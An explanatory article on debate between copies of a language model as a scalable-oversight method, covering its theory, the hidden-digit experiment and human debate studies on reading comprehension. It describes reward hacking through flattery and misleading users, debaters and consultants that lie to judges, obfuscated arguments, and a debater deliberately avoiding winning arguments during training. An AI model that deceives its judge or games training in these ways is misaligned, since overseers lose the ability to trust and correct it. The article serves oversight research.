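# Debate between copies of a model as an aid to human judges: how it works and where the evidence supports it

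## What is debate between copies of a model, and how is its help to a judge measured?

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two AI systems, usually copies of one language model, argue against each other over a question and a judge decides which is right. The judge is a person, or a model weaker than the debaters, who could not easily settle the question alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check themselves. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, code and disputed factual claims. Their results disagree, partly because the experiments use different tasks and compare debate with different alternatives.

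### The supervision problem

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely by rewarding outputs that a rater approves of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. When another language model does the rating, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In both methods, approval is a fair stand-in for quality only while the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one.

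Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by how far a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but can still be judged. For example, someone who can't control a robot's joints can still see whether it has done a backflip. In the hardest tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to find, so a high rating no longer means the answer is good. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives some ordinary examples of work that is hard to check. Checking a graduate-level physics solution takes expertise, checking a literature review takes a great deal of time, and finding a race condition in code (a bug that appears only when parallel processes run in a particular order) takes closer attention than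 most reviewers can give.

A model trained on the ratings of such a reviewer can get a higher reward for an answer that looks right than for one that is right. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training reward rises but performance on the task stays the same or gets worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user as habits that raters tend to reward by mistake. Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the problem. In an accompanying blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. They still see little choice but to use model judges, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which no person could read fast enough to supply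 a reward.

Supervision that holds up under these conditions is called scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to supervise models reliably and to keep doing so after they reach broadly human-level performance. Debate is one of several proposals for achieving this, in which a second copy of the model being supervised is meant to help the judge.

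### How a debate runs

In the 2018 procedure, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and might be told simply, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximizing its own chance of winning.

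An invented example shows how debate might help a judge. Both debaters can read a forty-page story that the judge cannot, and they disagree about why a character named Maren leaves the lighthouse. The first says her brother has fallen ill, and the second says she has quarrelled with the keeper. The second debater opens by quoting Maren's remark, "I will not spend another winter with that man," which seems to settle the question. The first quotes a letter that reaches Maren in the last chapter, "Come before the ice, he asks for you," and then points out that she makes the remark about the keeper in chapter one, where the next paragraph begins, "She stayed, of course, as she had every winter." The second replies that resentment builds up over years, but quotes no line to support this. The judge decides for the brother after reading a few dozen words of the story.

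Every quotation in that exchange is genuine. An unopposed advocate for the quarrel would have quoted only the remark about the keeper, and the judge could not have known what the next paragraph said. Experiments with hidden stories usually give the judge some protection against invented quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a tool that compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified or unverified, and they told judges to trust only the verified ones. Such a tool confirms only that the words occur in the story, so it is up to the opponent to dispute what the debater claims they mean.

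One model can play both sides because a prompt is enough to set its role. The software that runs the debate calls the same model twice, each time with the rules, the answer it must defend and the transcript so far. Each copy can also write out reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. Using copies keeps the sides equal in skill, so if the side defending the correct answer wins far more often, the reason cannot be that it had the better debater.

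Debate formats vary between experiments. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds in which both sides wrote at the same time, without seeing each other's current argument; Arnesen and colleagues ran two. Other designs have the debaters speak in turn, which may give the last speaker an advantage, or let the judge ask questions between rounds. Experiments also need to control length, because model judges tend to favour whoever writes more. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per argument and a lone advocate 300, so that the judge read about the same amount in either case.

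A more important difference is who chooses the answers. In fixed-side debate, the experimenter supplies two answers, one correct and one wrong, and assigns a copy to each, so one copy always has to defend the wrong answer. In proposer–critic debate, one copy (the proposer) writes its own answer and the other (the critic) assesses it. The judge then decides whether that single answer is correct instead of choosing between two. This suits work such as programs and proofs, which do not come with a wrong alternative.

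Critics' incentives differ between experiments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic decides whether to agree or disagree with the proposer, and both can win or lose. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic is rewarded only for rejection. They sample the judge's verdict eight times and give the proposer a reward *r* equal to the share of votes in its favour, while the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One of the prompts they tried instructs the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still gets more reward if it persuades the judge to reject them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare this kind of critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts.

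All these designs end with a judge's decision, unlike the "multi-agent debate" methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote.

### Reaching a verdict and training a model

People can run a debate to get a verdict they can act on for a single question, or run debates on many questions to train a better model. In training, each verdict serves as a reward, so whatever helped a debater win becomes more likely next time. When the debaters are copies of the model being trained, this is self-play, the technique behind the strongest chess and Go programs. In the simplest arrangement, the judge stays fixed. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a variant that also trains the judge, using feedback on whether its decisions are correct in a domain where people know the answers.

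Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, in which case a model that learned to win debates would learn to open with the truth. After training, the debate is no longer necessary because the user needs only the model's opening answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton follow the same plan, keeping the proposer's first response at deployment and discarding the rest. They would therefore count the protocol as working correctly even if the critic lies, provided that the proposer's first answer is correct.

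Two numbers can measure success. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. They can move in opposite directions. For example, a proposer might solve 70 of 100 problems before training, and the judge might accept 60 of those 70 solutions and reject 20 of the 30 wrong ones, for a judge accuracy of 80%. After training, the proposer solves 80, but the critic has learned to make the judge more suspicious, so the judge accepts only 40 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Proposer accuracy has risen by ten points, but judge accuracy has fallen to 58%. This training would satisfy a developer who wants a model that solves problems but leave the verdicts too unreliable for a user to depend on.

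An experiment that only prompts models to debate, without training them, gives at best indirect evidence about training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where the debaters were not trained on the judges' verdicts. Like most of the larger experiments, their study also used models in place of human judges, because models are cheaper and faster. But a weak model and a person may fail in different ways. There are therefore three separate questions: whether debate helps people judge, whether it helps weaker models judge, and whether training on it improves a model's answers. A good result on one is not enough to answer the others.

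### What the judge lacks

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers need to know the answers to score an experiment. They therefore usually choose questions they can already answer and handicap the judge. Bowman and colleagues took this design, called sandwiching, from an earlier proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of experts. The supervisors try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the result only at the end. In practice, most studies use a dataset's answer key instead of experts.

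The judge's handicap takes two forms. With an information gap, the debaters can see something that the judge cannot, such as the story about Maren. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same material but the debaters are better at the task than the judge, as when a strong model argues about a piece of mathematics before a weak one.

A judge who has not read the story knows almost nothing about it, so nearly any true excerpt helps. Debate can help such a judge just by quoting passages, as Elasky and colleagues observe of the earlier experiments on hidden texts. If the judge can already see the whole problem, debate helps only when the arguments make it easier to check. Kenton and colleagues, who extended debate beyond hidden texts in 2024, made the related point that a superhuman system would presumably differ from its supervisors in reasoning and knowledge, and not merely in having read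 a document that they have not. Much of the evidence rests on an information gap because one is easy to create and control, but this kind of ignorance is unusual in that the judge could remove it by reading the story.

### What debate has to beat

The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question without help. If the answer depends on a text hidden from the judge, the judge can only make an educated guess, so its accuracy sets a floor. Its accuracy when it can read the text sets something like a ceiling. When there is no hidden text, direct answering is a much stronger baseline, because the judge has all the information it needs and is limited only by its ability.

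Comparing debate with direct answering cannot show whether the opposition between debaters helps the judge, so researchers also compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. The judge can often question the consultant. Consultancy comes in several forms, and how much debate appears to help depends heavily on which one is used.

In assigned consultancy the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. Khan and colleagues ran every question both ways and averaged the two results, which has the same effect as tossing a fair coin. In open consultancy the consultant defends the answer it chose itself. Arnesen and colleagues added two further forms. Ensembled consultancy takes two separate consultations, one for each answer, and averages the judge's ratings, which cancels out any general tendency to believe whoever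 is talking. Double consultancy puts the two one-sided cases in front of the judge together. The judge then hears both sides, as in a debate, but neither consultant has read the other's case or can answer it, so any remaining advantage for debate measures what refutation contributes. (Double consultancy turned out to close most of the gap between debate and the ordinary assigned form.)

Suppose a judge always believes the consultant, and so is right exactly as often as the consultant is. If a coin toss assigns the consultant's side, the judge is right 50% of the time. If an open consultant picks its own side and is right on 85% of questions, the judge is right on 85% too. If debate brings the judge to 75% accuracy, that same 75% is 25 points above assigned consultancy but 10 points below open consultancy.

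The numbers are invented but realistic. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without one, and 71% of questions that involved images. Judges also tend to believe the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, before they trained it to judge, sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

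In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that assigned consultancy, in which the expert must argue for a randomly chosen answer, is an artificially weak baseline for debate. He described it as one round of debate with one side removed at random, which makes it nearly certain to lose to the complete debate. It is also unrealistic, because someone who wanted an expert's answer would not start by telling the expert which answer to defend.

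He also meant the open form to work even with a consultant that would deceive the judge if it could. In his version, training rewards the consultant more the more convincing the judge finds it, and the side it chooses becomes the final answer. Let *c* be how convincing the best case for the correct answer is, and *w* the same for the wrong answer. If *c* is greater than *w*, and the consultant knows it, arguing for the truth earns more reward, so even a dishonest consultant will do it. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition, but the judge must also know how convincing a correct answer should sound, because the judge hears only one case. Assigning sides by coin toss has an advantage only where *c* does not exceed *w*. If the two are equal, a hostile open consultant can get every such question wrong, while the assigned form would get half of them right.

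Roger also built a toy case in which open consultancy beats debate. True arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is very noisy, and the consultant cannot predict the noise. A judge who compares two arguments therefore picks the right one barely more than half the time, while an open consultant, which must choose its answer in advance, does best by backing the truth on every question. Roger called some of his assumptions unrealistic, including that two arguments presented side by side are each as convincing as they would be alone. A commenter on the post disputed that last assumption. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational as readily as a proof that it is irrational if each came alone, but comparing the two exposes the bad one. Roger granted that debate would probably do better than open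 consultancy with very capable systems, but held that when this starts to matter, and for which tasks, is an empirical question.

Another commenter, who had worked on experiments with assigned consultancy, defended the coin toss as a way to measure how much a judge, starting from nothing, learns from a form of supervision. If the model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it at all. This seems correct, and so does Roger's objection, because they answer different questions. Assigned consultancy is a reasonable control for testing whether an opponent adds anything to a one-sided argument. But deciding whether to use debate at all requires knowing what simpler methods would achieve, and beating assigned consultancy is little evidence that debate is worth using. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the 50/50 form is probably a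 weak baseline. They also reported results for open consultancy and for an open form of debate, in which one debater picks its preferred answer and the other has to oppose it.

The open consultants in most later experiments are milder than Roger's because they are only prompted, not trained to convince the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out this difference in *Confirmation bias* and add that even untrained consultants are hard to outperform reliably. They recommend comparing every protocol with simply accepting the model's answer.

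A judge who always accepts the model's answer can score higher on accuracy and still be useless as supervision. If the model answers 340 of 400 questions correctly, this judge is right 85% of the time but catches none of the 60 errors. A judge who, after an open debate, is right 75% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers is less accurate overall but catches 45 of those errors.

| | Always believes the consultant | Right 75% of the time after debate |
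|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 340) | 340 | 255 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 60) | 0 | 45 |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The credulous judge has the higher accuracy but has caught none of the model's mistakes. That judge's verdicts are worthless as a training reward because every answer earns the same. Elasky and colleagues therefore prefer macro-F1, shown in the last row. The F1 score for a class of answers combines the share of its members that the judge identified with the share of answers the judge put in that class that belong there. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers with equal weight, so a judge who never says "wrong" gets zero for one of the two scores. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient for a similar purpose. It measures how closely verdicts track the truth and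 also gives little credit for repeating the more common verdict.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes replacing judge accuracy as the main measure of a protocol with how much more the protocol rewards a model for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If a judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everybody gives both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero. In a small demonstration with 100 grade-school mathematics questions, debate scored highest of the protocols tested, and consultancy scored below a judge who heard no argument. The scores are less reliable if the models refuse to argue for a falsehood on request or argue for it badly.

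## Why would the truthful side be expected to win?

The case for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false answer to a complicated question usually needs support from further statements, and either at least one of those statements is also false or the answer does not follow from them. The liar has to defend every statement and the reasoning that connects them, while the opponent needs to expose only one fault to win. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

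"AI safety via debate" gives an informal example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides after every statement, so the debate should stop only when one debater has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objections and replies rather than listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the temperature in February. A debater who abandons that line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses.

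That rule keeps debates short. The judge needs to see only one line of argument because a strong debater with a better objection would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate individual moves can still watch two professionals play and conclude that the winner is probably stronger.

### Halving the dispute

When the dispute is about a calculation, the debaters can narrow it in a fixed number of steps. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, but adding up a ledger works the same way. Suppose a ledger holds 1,024 payments that total 52,310. The proposer claims that they total 52,400, and the critic says this is wrong. The judge could check the total with 1,023 additions but has time for only about a dozen.

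The proposer must now give a subtotal for each half of the ledger. It gives 26,050 and 26,350, and the judge confirms that these add up to 52,400. The critic has worked out that the second half really comes to 26,260, so it disputes that half. The proposer must then split that half in the same way, and the number of payments in dispute falls from 512 to 256, then 128, and so on. After ten halvings, one payment remains. The proposer has to claim that it was 137, the judge looks in the ledger and finds 47, and the critic wins.

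The proposer cannot avoid this, because two correct subtotals never add up to an incorrect total. Whether it puts the extra 90 in one half or spreads it over both, at least one half will be wrong, and the critic can name that half. But if an honest proposer gives only correct subtotals, every route the critic could choose ends at a payment that matches the ledger. The proposer therefore does best to open with the correct total. Doubling the length of the ledger adds only one round, so a million payments take twenty rounds.

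This works only because the critic had already added up the ledger. Suppose instead that it knows the total is wrong, perhaps from a bank balance, but cannot compute the subtotals. Suppose also that one payment accounts for the whole error. The critic then has to guess which half to name ten times in a row. It reaches the bad payment with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, no better than if the judge had checked one payment at random. In every other case the judge finds a correct entry and wrongly decides for the proposer.

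A ledger also suits debate because the judge can look at the disputed payment and neither debater can alter it. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody shows the coin. A ledger's total is also just the sum of its parts. When a conclusion depends on several kinds of evidence, one debater can summarise the evidence and the other can challenge part of the summary. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether this gives the right result when the parts combine in a more complicated way than addition. Simulations with random steps are also hard to debate, because a liar could choose an individually plausible outcome for each step and still reach an end state that would almost never occur.

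### The complexity theorem

Irving and colleagues generalised the argument using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the question. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, and theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. In their theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes replaces the human judge, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

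NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a judge can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be very hard to find out whether a van can visit 200 addresses in under 500 kilometres, but anyone given a suitable route can add up the distances. The judge therefore needs only one adviser, who supplies the route.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger, although nobody has proved this. One PSPACE question is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the rules limit the number of moves. An adviser cannot prove that such a win exists by listing winning moves, because the list would have to cover every possible reply.

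Write H(q, x) for the judge's verdict on question q after reading a statement x. A single adviser can establish claims of the form ∃x H(q, x), which means that some statement x makes the judge say yes. If a second debater can reply with y, the debate decides whether ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), that is, whether the first debater has a statement that makes the judge say yes whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues let the number of turns grow polynomially with the size of the question. A textbook result then implies that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally.

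The contrast between one adviser and two debaters is less sharp than the 2018 comparison of NP with PSPACE suggests. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that a judge who can interrogate a single untrusted adviser can also check any PSPACE answer, by a theorem from 1992. But that theorem fails when the judge relies on a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it reached its answers, and the paper represents human judgement as a black box. Two competing debaters can still help such a judge. This is the strongest theoretical reason for having an opponent, and the 2018 comparison does not bring it out.

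"Optimal play" means that each debater always makes the best move available, however much computation it takes to find. Suppose the debaters dispute how many primes there are among all numbers of up to 300 binary digits. The debate only has to halve the range 300 times, but the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps to produce the first count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main objection in 2023 was that the honest debater may need exponentially many steps to win.

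Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe the 2018 protocol of Irving and colleagues as one for debaters with unlimited computing power. Against an opponent with limited computing power, a liar may be able to win with an obfuscated argument, whose faulty step neither side can locate. Several later protocols try to prevent this. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the theorem as grounds for hope that the models and their training, rather than the judge, would limit debate.

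### How much the judge has to read

A debate of polynomial length can still be far too long for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how little of a debate the judge can inspect and still decide correctly. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting both the debate and the data the question is about.

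Their main technique is cross-examination. In the ledger debate, the proposer would write out all 1,023 additions at once instead of giving subtotals round by round. The critic would point to one that is wrong, and the judge would read the critic's pointer and check only that addition. In the general version, the calculation is a circuit of *s* simple logic gates with two inputs each. Identifying one gate takes log₂ *s* bits, and checking it takes three more (its two inputs and its output), so the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

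The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. The debaters hold their debate, the proposer then writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict on it, and the critic points to a mistake. Together with the 2018 theorem, this means that for any problem in PSPACE the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge a fixed set of hints for each input length.)

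Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is roughly the minimum for a question whose answer depends on all million bits, but their upper bound rises with the size of the judge's computation. For a computation of a trillion gates, the bound would be about 43 queries, which is still very little for the judge to read.

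Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a judge who picks at random which parts of a debate to read needs only a constant number of its bits, with a limited chance of error. They compared this judge to a busy voter who hears a few randomly chosen sound bites. This goes further than the 2026 result in one respect, but their judge could read the question's data freely, whereas the 2026 measure also counts bits read from that data.

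Debate reduces the judge's work by giving more of it to the debaters. The proposer has to write out a calculation that may be enormous, and the critic has to search all of it for the mistake. The 2026 proofs again assume that both sides have unlimited computing power. Bits are also a poor measure of how much a person has to read, since a person may need pages of context to understand one disputed step of an argument in English. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debates between actual language models need as little inspection as the theory predicts.

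### The experiment with hidden digits

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a digit that is hidden from the judge. One debater commits to the correct label and the other to a wrong one. They take turns revealing single non-black pixels until four or six are visible, and the judge picks whichever of the two labels fits those pixels better.

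The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from random selections of four or six pixels. The debaters were untrained and chose their pixels with a search program that explored 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge's network freely. The liar could also try all nine wrong labels on each image, and it won if any succeeded. The table shows how often the judge was right.

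| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate without commitment to a label | Debate with both labels fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In a blog post about the experiment, Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain pixels that would convince a judge of the truth than pixels that would convince a judge of a lie. The judge therefore learns more from three pixels chosen by the honest debater and three chosen by the dishonest one than from six random pixels.

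Part of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% comes from the judge having fewer options. With random pixels it must choose among ten digits, but once both debaters have committed to an answer it chooses between two. Debates without commitment are a fairer comparison, because the judge considers all ten digits and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. In these, debate adds 15 points over random pixels when the judge sees six pixels and 11.5 when it sees four. Commitment adds the rest by preventing the liar from adapting its claim to the pixels already revealed. The experiment also had no consultancy condition to compare with debate.

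The rules of evidence also affected which lies succeeded. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater could not show the judge a gap where an 8 would have a line.

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey built a mathematical model from this game in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). In their model, the debaters can only reveal true features of the world, and a judge with perfect statistical reasoning updates on each one. If the answer depends on no more features than each side has turns, the truthful side wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. Shorter debates can fail. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of twenty switches are on, each as likely to be on as off. A judge who sees only ten still has even odds, whichever ten the debaters choose.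 The halving method would settle the same question in five rounds at most, because it makes a debater commit to subtotals that the opponent can attack. The digit game does not include such commitments to intermediate claims, which give debate much of its theoretical power.

A sparse classifier is a poor guide to how people judge language. Unlike revealed pixels, which are always genuine, sentences can be false, ambiguous or irrelevant. The classifier also has no prior opinion about the image and no chain of reasoning to follow. The debaters could test their moves on an exact copy of it first. Irving and colleagues wrote that such models represent humans only "metaphorically". They also played an informal game among themselves in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but they reported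 no figures.

### What has to hold in practice

The argument applies to real debates only if the honest side can find the flaw. An experiment in which the story is hidden from the judge is a weak test of this, since a debater can look up the passage that refutes the lie. Mathematics and code are harder tests because a wrong step may look right to the debaters as well as to the judge.

The judge also has to recognise the flaw when a debater points it out. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the final dispute concerns one inference about concepts unfamiliar to the judge. The judge might be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, but Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this.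 They thought debate would work well if judges' ability was above some threshold, but did not know whether people are above it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the idea of a threshold, citing later work by Irving and Amanda Askell.

Training also has to produce good play. Self-play did this for Go, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees it. They described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Even debaters that play almost optimally might be far from honest.

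Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a more deliberate failure, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments during training so that training will not reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The researchers had only early ideas for ruling this out, and they did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for a system's safety based on debate.

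## Does debate between people help a judge who cannot read the text?

After the experiment with digits, researchers mostly at New York University tested debates in words between people. In two experiments published in 2022, written arguments did not make judges more accurate. In a third, published in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after an assigned consultancy. All three used questions from the same collection of texts, but the 2023 experiment differed in so many other ways that its results are hard to compare with the earlier ones.

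### A story as a stand-in for expertise

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 long English texts, built to test how well language models understand long documents. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, and most are science-fiction stories. Paid writers read each text in full before writing questions with four possible answers. Other people then answered the questions, some with no time limit and others with 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords.

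About half of the questions count as hard, meaning most of the hurried readers got them wrong. When new readers answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority answer matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard ones. The answers are therefore in the text, but readers rarely find them in a quick search.

For a debate, researchers keep the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The judge cannot see the story, so they depend on what the debaters choose to reveal, like someone overseeing an AI system that knows more than they do. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fictional. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes this setup as a stand-in for sandwiching, with someone who has read the story as the expert.

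### Two experiments with written arguments

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. For each question, a writer defended one of the two answers in up to 500 characters and added one to three excerpts from the story. The arguments for the two answers were independent, with no rebuttals. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

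The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. They could see the story for only 90 seconds. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had the excerpts from both sides, and in a third they had the story, the excerpts and the arguments. The table gives their accuracy, split by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
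|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Excerpts helped in every row, and judges who also had the arguments did slightly worse than those with excerpts alone. Opposing advocates selected the excerpts, so that part of the debate did help, but the arguments they added did not.

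Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments misled some judges because neither side pointed out the other's faults, and that debate might need several turns. They also disliked the artificial time limit, although pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them because they were too misleading. These judges were about as accurate as those who used the arguments.

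The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), kept the original arguments and added counter-arguments by paid professional writers. This time the judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot. They gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each and the story available throughout. They could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. The next table shows the verdicts after both rounds, and its last column leaves out abstentions.

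| Abstain if less than | What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% sure | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% sure | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% sure | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. The researchers reread a sample of the stories and rated every type of argument above 7 out of 10 on average. They also judged that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut.

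Parrish and colleagues concluded that the benefits of debate may not carry over to reading comprehension. They suspected that questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, were a particular problem because a writer can make a reasonable case for either answer. Another possible reason is that the judges had little need for the debaters. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read 2,500 words in two five-minute judgments, which is half or more of a typical story. Reading the arguments also left less time for the story.

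### A debate the judge could question

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, on different stories. Twelve were undergraduates from the NYU debate team and six were members of the research team. The researchers used only hard questions that careful readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation would rarely be enough to answer them.

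Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, which the software highlighted. Between rounds, the judge could question the debaters and gave each answer being debated a probability, which the debaters could see. The judge decided when to end the debate.

Leaderboard scores encouraged judges to report their confidence honestly. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability *p* after choosing to continue *t* times scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. A judge who gave both answers 50% and stopped immediately scored −1. Before the penalty, a well-calibrated judge could expect about −0.47 at 90% confidence and −0.40 at 92%. Another round subtracted 0.05, so it was worthwhile if it would raise the judge's confidence from 90% to 92%. Debaters scored the logarithm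 of the probability that the judge gave their own answer, with no penalty for length, so a losing debater had no incentive to end the debate sooner.

The study used assigned consultancy, with the same rules as the debates except that the consultant had twice the space. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in two other conditions, but the judges were always people.

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error |
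|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

When people did the arguing, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Debate therefore brought judges fairly close to the limit. It revealed only 3.5% of the average story, compared with 5.8% in consultancy, and consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters together, so debate's advantage can't have come from showing the judge more of the text.

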